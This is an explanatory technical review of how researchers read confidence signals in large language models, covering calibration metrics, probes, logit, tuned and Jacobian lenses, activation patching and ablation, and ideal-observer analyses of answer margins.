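# Using internal confidence signals to interpret the decision processes of large language models

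## What confidence signals are and how researchers read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A confidence signal is any quantity from a model's outputs or internal computation that researchers treat as a measure of how sure the model is. Examples include the probability a model gives to its own answer and a written statement like "I am 80% confident." Developers use these signals to decide which answers to trust and when a model should decline to answer.

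A signal that shows how sure a model is may not show how the model decided. The signal may predict the model's choices because it is part of the process that produces them, or because the signal and the choices both depend on something else, such as how hard the question is. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers have mostly judged confidence signals by how well they predict correct answers, and that predicting them well does not establish what a signal represents.

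### From a question to a choice

Suppose a researcher gives a model this multiple-choice question: which metal is liquid at ordinary room temperature, (A) mercury, (B) gallium, (C) tin or (D) zinc? The model's software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B has 28. Both are open-weight models, meaning that their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone can inspect the models' activations, the numbers they compute along the way.

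Layers also move information between tokens, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing computed at the word "metal" can depend on the options that follow it. Researchers rely on this ordering when they try to find where in the text a piece of information first becomes available.

At the last token, just before the answer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into one raw score, or logit, for every token the model could write next. Suppose the letters A to D receive logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

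p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the four powers are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the probabilities are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The answer margin is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, and it determines their relative odds. The margin between A and B is 1, so A is *e* to the power of 1, or about 2.7, times as probable as B. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

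Dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax makes the distribution flatter or sharper. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities in the example become about 0.43, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top answer, and as it grows without limit, the four options become equally likely, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. Adjusting the temperature is a simple way to correct overconfident models. In temperature scaling, a method that goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), an engineer picks the one value that makes the probabilities best fit a set of held-out questions. The ranking of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Two models can therefore pick the same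 answer to every question and still differ widely in confidence.

### Three sources of confidence signals

Token probability, the 0.61 in the example, is the most direct source. It works well when a single token stands for the whole answer, but less well for open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and it divides its probability among them. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by sampling many answers, grouping those that mean the same, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

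Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "almost certain". It requires no access to the model's internals, so it is useful for the many commercial systems that do not reveal token probabilities. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token for "true" in response to this second question.

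The remaining source is the model's activations. To build a probe, a researcher records the activations at one layer and one token for many questions, labels each question with an outcome (such as right or wrong, or answered or declined), and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. If the probe also succeeds on questions it was not trained on, the outcome is decodable at that layer and token. A related tool, the lens, turns a middle layer's activations into a prediction over words.

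### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a signal is from this standard. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten at 0.6 and gets six right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1.

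AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.3, the correct answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Random confidence scores give about 0.5. Researchers can replace correctness with any other yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the model will decline to answer.

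A signal can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model answers ten questions, gets seven right and reports 0.7 confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the signal doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead reports 0.99 for the seven correct answers and 0.95 for the three wrong ones, its AUROC rises to a perfect 1.0, but its ECE rises to about 0.28. Real models show milder versions of this. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that two models stated in words. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lower calibration error, 0.06 against 0.12 for Gemma 3 27B, but Gemma was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.65.

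AUROC is usually more informative than calibration about how a model decides, because changing the temperature can correct calibration without changing any of the model's choices. Neither measure provides evidence about causation.

### The early result and what became of it

Much of the subject goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022). They tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When a question listed its options by letter, as the metal question does, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers closely matched how often it was right across a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. It also depended on format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened accuracy and calibration, and even the largest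 model chose that option too rarely.

The team then used P(True) to have models judge their own proposed answers. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers that scored above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. They also added an output to the model, P(IK), for the probability that "I know", and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Unlike training a probe, this adjusted the whole model along with the new output. After training on trivia questions, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion test. Training on a wider mix of tasks that included story completion raised the story-completion AUROC to 0.853.

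Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for anyone. They took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Part of the signal was therefore specific to the individual model, but the gaps were only about six percentage points, so much of the signal could still reflect question difficulty.

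Later work found that calibration holds best for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and weakens after the further training that turns them into assistants. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are calibrated because training for prediction should correct errors that are easy to fix. For example, if a model were right only 60% of the time when it gave an answer a 70% probability, lowering that probability would improve its predictions. They found that base models were well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, not just on single tokens. Instruction training by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, broke this calibration, and so did having the model write out its reasoning first.

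Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Instruction training, together with the chat format in which people normally use such models, raised accuracy by almost five percentage points on average but worsened calibration, raising ECE by 0.158. For Gemma 3 27B, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.25. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) offers an explanation: most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score, and training rewards confident guesses.

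How much this loss of calibration matters depends on how the signal is used. Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration in assistants trained on human preferences, but using the same temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different tests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a problem that is harder to correct by adjusting the temperature. They showed instruction-trained models the same answer twice, once as the model's own earlier reply and once as a suggestion from the user. When the answer appeared as the model's own, P(True) was higher by 0.158 on average and confidence expressed in words was higher by 0.268. Since the question and answer were the same in both cases, at least part of what these signals measure is unrelated to the evidence for the answer.

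### Steering, patching and ablation

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its output probabilities, its statements or probes without changing its activations. To test whether a confidence signal affects the output, they change the activations and see if the output changes.

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations. One common way to compute the vector starts with two groups of prompts, such as those on which the model states high confidence and those on which it states low confidence. The researcher averages each group's activations at one layer and one token, then subtracts the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. If the resulting direction matters at that layer and token, adding a multiple of it while the model processes a new prompt should raise stated confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

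Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations of one component, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. Many experiments use a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. The model processes the corrupted prompt with a few activations restored from the clean run, and the researcher measures how much of the original behaviour returns. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) sets out this design formally.

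Ablation removes information from a network. In mean ablation, the researcher replaces the activations at one place with their average over many prompts, which erases whatever distinguishes the current prompt from the others. Using the average disrupts the network less than using zeros or random noise, which can push it into states it never reaches in ordinary use. If the behaviour changes, it depended on what the ablation removed. Researchers therefore use ablation to test whether a behaviour needs the information at one place, whereas they use patching to test whether that information is enough to produce it.

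Researchers can sometimes decode a model's stated confidence from its activations at a token even though steering those activations has no effect on that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found this at several tokens in Gemma 3 27B in their study of verbal confidence.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Neuroscientists asked the same question about people and animals well before anyone asked it about language models. When someone judges whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, does their confidence come from the evidence that led to the choice, or from a separate evaluation of the choice? Fleming and Daw (2017) expressed these alternatives as mathematical models in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*.

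In the first-order model, the sign of a single internal variable determines the choice, positive for right and negative for left, and the variable's distance from zero determines the confidence. The system always chooses the side that its evidence favours, so its confidence in a two-way choice can never fall below 0.5. It therefore cannot detect its own errors, because its evidence would have to favour the other option, and it would then have chosen that option.

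The second-order model has one variable for the choice and one for confidence, each with its own noise and with some correlation between them. Fleming and Daw compare this to an actor who makes the choice and a rater who sees related but not identical evidence and judges whether the actor got it right. The rater can conclude that the actor was wrong, so confidence can fall below 0.5. The rater also learns from the action itself. In one simulation, the rater's own evidence was neutral, yet confidence was around 0.7 because the model factored in how reliable the actor usually was. When the two variables are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the second-order model reduces to the first-order one. A postdecisional model falls between these two models. In it, the same evidence keeps accumulating after the choice and can overturn it.

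Behaviour alone does not always distinguish these three models, because they all predict that stronger evidence raises confidence when the choice is correct and lowers it when the choice is wrong. Neuroscience has not settled on one of them either. Ariel Zylberberg argues in The Transmitter's *Is confidence a second thought—or part of the first one?* (2026) that neural circuits may compute confidence and choice together in some settings.

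For a language model, first-order confidence would be a readout of the same token probabilities that selected the answer. Second-order confidence would draw on a partly separate evaluation of the answer. Error detection is weaker evidence for second-order confidence in models than in people, because a model that samples its tokens can give an answer other than the most probable one. In the metal example, it will answer B 22% of the time, even though the original logits rank A higher. The model could use those logits to flag the error without a second evaluation.

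### Four claims of rising strength

Evidence about a confidence signal can support any of four claims, each of which asks for more than the one before:

1. The signal predicts the decision. Across many questions, it lets a researcher forecast what the model will do better than chance allows.
2. The signal is decodable before the decision. A probe can recover it from activations at a point where the model has not yet produced its answer.
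3. Changing the signal changes the decision. Steering, patching or ablation at that place alters what the model does, and comparable changes elsewhere do not.
4. The signal is the quantity the model normally uses to decide. It plays this role in ordinary runs, when nobody is intervening.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, draw similar lines using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates observed associations from the effects of interventions. Prediction and early decoding show only associations, the ladder's lowest rung, however accurate the probe. In the paper's example, a probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations. Researchers may then say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer could be driving both the activations and the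 refusals. If intervening on the layer changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal.

The step from the third claim to the fourth is easy to miss because a successful intervention looks so much like an explanation. Makelov and colleagues showed how such an intervention can mislead. In a simplified version of their argument, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 for the Colosseum prompt, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both prompts, though later layers would produce "Paris" if it were 1. Patching from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves the Colosseum activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris". The patch works by changing the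 second coordinate, which is 0 in both ordinary runs, and it does so only because the prompts differ in the first, which normally has no effect. They found this pattern in real language models on two tasks, one of them factual recall. On the other task they also found a direction that held up under further checks, and they argue that patches to the residual stream carry less risk of this illusion.

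Ablation can mislead in the opposite direction. If a model has two routes to the same decision, removing one may change nothing even though the model normally uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. They recommend checks that include using replacement values that occur naturally, making edits of matched size in other directions, and testing alternative routes through the network. A study that reports only a successful edit therefore gets as far as the third claim.

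When the software picks the top-scoring token, the answer margin in the final logits determines the output by construction, so it meets the fourth claim without any experiment. This explains only the last step of the decision, because the earlier layers produce those logits.

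## How a choice takes shape across a model's layers

Researchers can see how the earlier layers produce the final logits by applying a lens at each layer in turn and tracking how the ranking of possible answers changes. Different lenses can give different results for the same model.

### Reading a prediction at a middle layer

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, its final state is the state at any middle layer plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, leaves out those later additions. It takes the residual stream h at layer ℓ and applies the two operations that the model normally performs only at the end: a rescaling step (Norm) and multiplication by the final matrix, W:

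LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

The resulting scores are the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In ordinary use the model never makes this prediction, and later layers work from the activations, not from the scores. So a "prediction" at layer 10 describes the activations in terms of output words.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this description is often poor. In two of the models they tested, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the token the model had last read. One reason is that a model can represent the same information differently at different layers. Another is that later layers may add much the same thing on every prompt, which the logit lens leaves out. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a constant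 vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only A and b, so that the lens's probabilities at each layer matched the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, the scores for answers A and B, and ignore the rescaling. At layer 10 the scores are (1, 2), so the logit lens gives B. The later layers add (3, 0) whatever the question, so the model ends at (4, 2) and answers A. A tuned lens would learn to add (3, 0) and would give A at layer 10. This correctly predicts the model's answer, even though B has the higher score at layer 10.

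Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model also uses. They found the directions in the activations that most affected the lens's output, then removed them from the model one at a time by mean ablation. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens also tended to most affect the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens and the model therefore use similar information, but the model may not yet have reached the lens's prediction by that layer.

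### Frequent words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open-weight models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia more than 75% of the time, but those tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced almost 80% of these early predictions. Across the four models, later layers replaced roughly 60% to 80% of early-layer predictions.

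In a pattern called "guess-then-refine", a model's early layers have gathered little context, so the best available guess is a common word such as "the". Later layers replace it with a word that fits the passage.

But the guess may come from the lens rather than the model. If early activations contain little information about the next word, a lens trained to match the final output will do best by reproducing the model's average output, which favours common words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found evidence of this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely in the vector b, which is the same for every input.

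Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the training method itself favours frequent words. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early prediction. This makes a simple training bias less likely, but a lens with little information could still default to common words. The pattern disappeared with the logit lens, and rare tokens dominated the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures at those depths. The safer conclusion is that early layers hold too little context for a good prediction, whether or not the model "guesses" there.

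### Gathering the options, then choosing

The evidence is stronger for questions with a fixed set of answers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a question from one of four tasks. These included MMLU, where the answer is a letter from A to D, and SST, where the model labels a text's sentiment as "positive" or "negative". At each layer, they used the tuned lens to rank the whole vocabulary and tracked the average rank of the valid answers.

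The valid answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, then changed order among themselves in the second half. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading letter on MMLU questions kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On sentiment questions, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

The researchers then tested this two-phase account by patching instead of using a lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question and stored the residual stream at the token just before the answer. Then they ran the model on an MMLU question and replaced the residual stream at the token just before its answer with the stored one from the same layer. The model still answered with a letter when they patched an early layer, but when they patched a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative", which makes no sense for an MMLU question.

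The patch changes a single token position, so the MMLU question remains intact at all earlier tokens. After an early patch, later layers can still use the question to rank the four answer letters highest, but after a late patch they no longer do so, and the sentiment labels carry through to the output. The test relies only on the model's output, so a flaw in the tuned lens could not have produced the result.

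The lens also located the boundary fairly well. Gupta and colleagues defined the boundary as the first layer at which the valid answers fill all the top ranks. In GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this matched the layer at which patching began to change the type of answer. The lens put the boundary too late in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral", an invalid answer, stayed near the top on sentiment questions.

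Patching between two tasks does not show when the model selects one of the valid answers. A late patch would lead to "negative" whether the model had already selected that label or had only narrowed the answer to the two labels. Patching between two MMLU questions with different correct letters would help distinguish these possibilities.

### When the answer stops changing

Prediction depth is the layer after which a model's top answer no longer changes. If a lens gives B, A, C, A, A and A at six successive layers, the prediction depth is layer 4. It measures where a model settles on an answer within a single pass through the network, though a model that writes out its reasoning can also settle on one partway through the text.

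Belrose and colleagues took prediction depth, the layer at which a model's answer settles, from earlier work on image classifiers and tested it on Pythia 12B. They compared each question's prediction depth with the point in training when the model's answer stopped changing. On every task they report, answers that took longer to learn also tended to settle at later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. When they used the logit lens instead, the correlation turned negative on two tasks, so prediction depth depends partly on the lens used to measure it.

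In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested whether models settle on an answer later when they are unsure. They studied five models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct, on 11 multiple-choice datasets, treating wrong answers as uncertain and right answers as certain. At each layer, they used the tuned lens to compute the probability of the letter the model would finally choose, counting only the valid letters. They then averaged these probabilities separately for right and wrong answers.

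The probability rose abruptly at the same layers in both groups. Prediction depths also clustered at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that models select their outputs at certain layers, largely regardless of uncertainty.

Some of their own results point the other way. After the abrupt rise, wrong answers had a consistently lower probability than right ones. Wrong answers also tended to settle slightly later. Several datasets came in more than one version, which gave 85 combinations of model and test. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of them, though it was below 0.3 in 58 and never above 0.49. (These counts come from the paper's table; its text gives slightly different shares.)

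Using wrong answers to stand in for uncertain ones also makes any real relationship between uncertainty and prediction depth look weaker, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It is sure of 60 answers, 15 of which are wrong, and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right by luck. It always settles on the answers it is sure of at layer 18 and on its guesses at layer 22. The right answers then settle at layer 18.7 on average and the wrong ones at layer 20.7, so a real gap of four layers looks like a gap of two. Uncertainty completely determines prediction depth in this example, yet the correlation between being wrong and settling late is only 0.49, close to the highest value Kim and colleagues found.

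Default answers add more noise. If the lens tends to rank A first in the middle layers, as Gupta and colleagues saw in Pythia-6.9B, the model will seem to settle early on questions whose final answer is A, even if it has not yet compared the options.

A better test would group questions by a direct measure of uncertainty, such as the final answer margin. Until such a test is run, the results of Kim and colleagues support a narrower claim, that when an answer settles in these models is a poor indicator of whether it is wrong.

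They also found that the gap in depth between right and wrong answers grew with a model's accuracy on a dataset, and suggested that more capable models may adapt more to uncertainty. The trend was statistically significant only in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B Instruct, not in the two largest models.

### Do harder problems take more layers?

Researchers can avoid the problem with wrong answers by setting the difficulty themselves. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) did this with short stories about families. In a two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". Longer stories require up to ten steps, but the answer is always a single token, so the model must work it out in one pass. The researchers tested open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters.

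The researchers chose the logit lens to see how close the activations at each layer were to a readable answer, rather than what those activations would become after further processing. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories.

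The researchers used patching as a second measure. They changed one family relation in a story so that the model gave a different answer, then restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring them at the changed word brings back the original answer only if later tokens have not yet taken up the new information. In longer stories, restoring them there stopped working at earlier layers, so the models had begun to combine information sooner. Curth and colleagues call the overall evidence for adaptive depth in these models limited.

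They found clearer evidence after training GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When training could change every parameter, correct answers to harder stories appeared at later layers, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those they had trained on. Training only the attention parts of the network preserved language ability. Answers then appeared at similar depths regardless of story length, though patching still showed that the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories.

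These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues. A ten-step story requires more computation than a two-step one, but a multiple-choice question that a model gets wrong may require no more computation than one it gets right. The model may lack the relevant fact, and extra layers would not supply it.

An answer that appears at a middle layer can also disappear in later layers. On ten-step stories, the logit lens found the right answer in Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50% of the time at middle layers, but the model's final accuracy was only 10%, and its top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because they did not use the chat format the model expects.

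### What a tuned lens can hide

Most of the layer-by-layer results above come from the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output. A lens trained this way can give the eventual answer as soon as the activations make it predictable, which may be well before the model has computed it. It can also miss intermediate steps, because it wasn't trained to find them.

Gurnee and colleagues saw both problems in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. On another prompt, where the next output was just white space, it gave white space.

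The abrupt rise that Kim and colleagues reported may therefore mark the layer at which the answer becomes predictable rather than the layer at which the model chooses it. The patching results of Gupta and colleagues are safer evidence because they do not depend on a lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose an alternative that measures the effects of activations instead of learning to forecast the output. Imagine changing the residual stream very slightly at one layer and one token. The change carries through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at that token and at every later one. A table of these shifts, known in calculus as a Jacobian matrix, records how strongly each number in the final state responds to each number in the earlier one. The researchers computed these matrices on 1,000 text samples and averaged them to get a single matrix J for each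 layer. The lens then uses J in place of all the later layers:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J left activations unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many texts shows what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. In the two-number example, the later layers add (3, 0) whatever happens at layer 10. The Jacobian lens measures only the effects of small changes at layer 10, so it leaves out that addition and gives B, the answer the activations favour at that layer.

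The Jacobian lens often finds concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out the steps, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. Patching experiments confirmed this order.

To test whether such concepts affect the answer, the researchers swapped them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" at middle layers. They measured how strongly the activations pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

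In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concepts took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer 8, swapping it would change the answer directly, and both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

In one experiment, the prompt gave the model a history of choices between A and B, ending in A. It then told the model that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Before the model answered, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words between the two versions reversed the model's choice in both. The model had therefore represented a strategy before it produced a letter, and that strategy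 affected its choice.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues varied uncertainty directly by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they were close to those for one country or the other. The Jacobian lens showed the country's name earlier for clear inputs than for evenly blended ones, so ambiguity did delay the result here. However, this ambiguity was about the meaning of a word, not the answer to a question.

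A signal can predict a model's decision well without having the most influence over it. Of the three lenses compared, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst. Yet on multi-step questions, removing a direction found by the Jacobian lens changed the model's output about twice as much as removing one found by either of the others.

In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that the tuned lens can obscure intermediate steps and that the Jacobian lens is useful for studying multi-step reasoning, though they rely on the Anthropic study for both points. They also note that the Jacobian lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "photo" in a readout might mean a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". They add that its readings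 are noisy in early layers and mostly show the coming output in the last layers.

Swaps also fail often on some kinds of content. In a wider test that required the same swap to work across several questions, 76 of 192 attempts succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly before the swap. The model may handle such concepts in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them, so a failed swap is weak evidence that a model does not use a concept.

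The Jacobian lens may also be less informative about ordinary multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions at each token across a wide band of Sonnet 4.5's layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. MMLU scores barely changed, so the model could still choose between A, B, C and D without most of the intermediate concepts the lens had found.

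## What the margin between two answers measures

The sign of the final answer margin shows which of two answers a model ranks higher, but the margin's size is harder to interpret. A margin of 2 instead of 0.5 could mean that the model has stronger evidence for its answer, or it could reflect something unrelated to the question, such as a general preference for the letter A. Kumaran and colleagues investigated this in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using a method that neuroscientists developed to study confidence in animals and people.

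### The ideal observer

The method, statistical decision confidence, compares a real decision-maker with an ideal one. Suppose an observer must say which of two patches has the higher contrast. The experimenter sets the evidence, Δ, as the contrast of the right patch minus that of the left. The observer has access only to a noisy version of it:

d = Δ + ε

Here ε is random noise. As in the first-order model of Fleming and Daw, the sign of d determines the choice. Confidence is the probability that the choice is correct given d, and it rises with the absolute value of d. Suppose Δ is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The choice is then correct 62% of the time when the absolute value of d is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

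Nobody can observe d directly in a language model, so Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the answer margin behaves as d should. The ideal-observer model predicts four patterns:

1. The more the evidence favours an option, the more often the model chooses it.
2. The average margin shifts steadily from one option towards the other as the evidence does.
3. Among questions with equally strong evidence, answers with larger margins are more often correct.
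4. As the evidence gets stronger, the size of the margin rises on correct answers and falls on errors.

Plotted on a graph, the last pattern gives two lines that spread apart like half of an X, so researchers call it the folded X. With the same unit noise as before, the ideal observer produces these values:

| Strength of evidence | Share of errors | Mean size of d when correct | Mean size of d when wrong |
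|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

At a strength of 2, an error occurs only if the noise pushes d more than 2 units the wrong way. Noise that large is rare, and when it occurs it usually exceeds 2 by only a little, so d ends up just past zero. At a strength of 0.5, ordinary noise can carry d well past zero. The margin on errors therefore tends to shrink as questions get easier. The folded X rules out a margin that simply grows whenever a question gets easier, because that margin would grow on errors too.

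### Contrast, size and shape

The researchers tested versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B that accept images. The models judged which of two noisy patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. A fourth model, Gemini Flash 3, did only the contrast task. It writes out its reasoning before answering, so the researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and measured the margin there.

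A person who sees the same image twice responds slightly differently each time, but these models compute identical logits for identical inputs. To get the variation the theory requires, the researchers changed details that should not affect the answer. They drew a new random texture for every patch, moved the shapes by up to six pixels and varied the rectangle's size by up to 6%. Images with the same evidence then produced different margins, and these differences substituted for the noise in human responses.

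Qwen showed all four patterns on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the strength of the evidence predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.864. The margin reached 0.907, and the two together reached 0.926. Within groups of images of similar difficulty, answers with larger margins were still more often correct. The folded X appeared as well: for each unit of added evidence, the size of the margin rose by 8.08 on correct answers and fell by 1.11 on errors. On the size task it rose by 7.21 and fell by 3.70. (Each task has its own unit of evidence, so only the signs are comparable between tasks.)

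The other models gave similar results. The only exception to the folded X was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the margin on errors stayed flat. This is weak evidence against the theory because the predicted fall depends on the shape of the noise. If the probability of large noise values falls exponentially instead of following a bell curve, the mean size of d on errors is the same at every strength of evidence. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size task because its accuracy was only 51%. On the shape task, the strength of the evidence predicted Gemma 4's correct answers better than the margin did (AUROC 0.908 against 0.815).

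The results are less clear-cut than the four patterns suggest, partly because Qwen was biased against answering "BELOW" on the size task. It gave the two answers equally often only when the lower circle's radius was about 6% larger than the upper one's. The margin therefore combined the model's evidence about the circles with its bias toward one answer, so a margin of zero did not mean that the evidence was balanced.

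In the shape task, no objective line separates "angular" from "round", so the researchers set each model's boundary at the point where it chose the two words equally often. That point was 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. An "error" on this task is therefore a departure from the model's own usual boundary, so the result shows that the margin tracks consistency, not accuracy.

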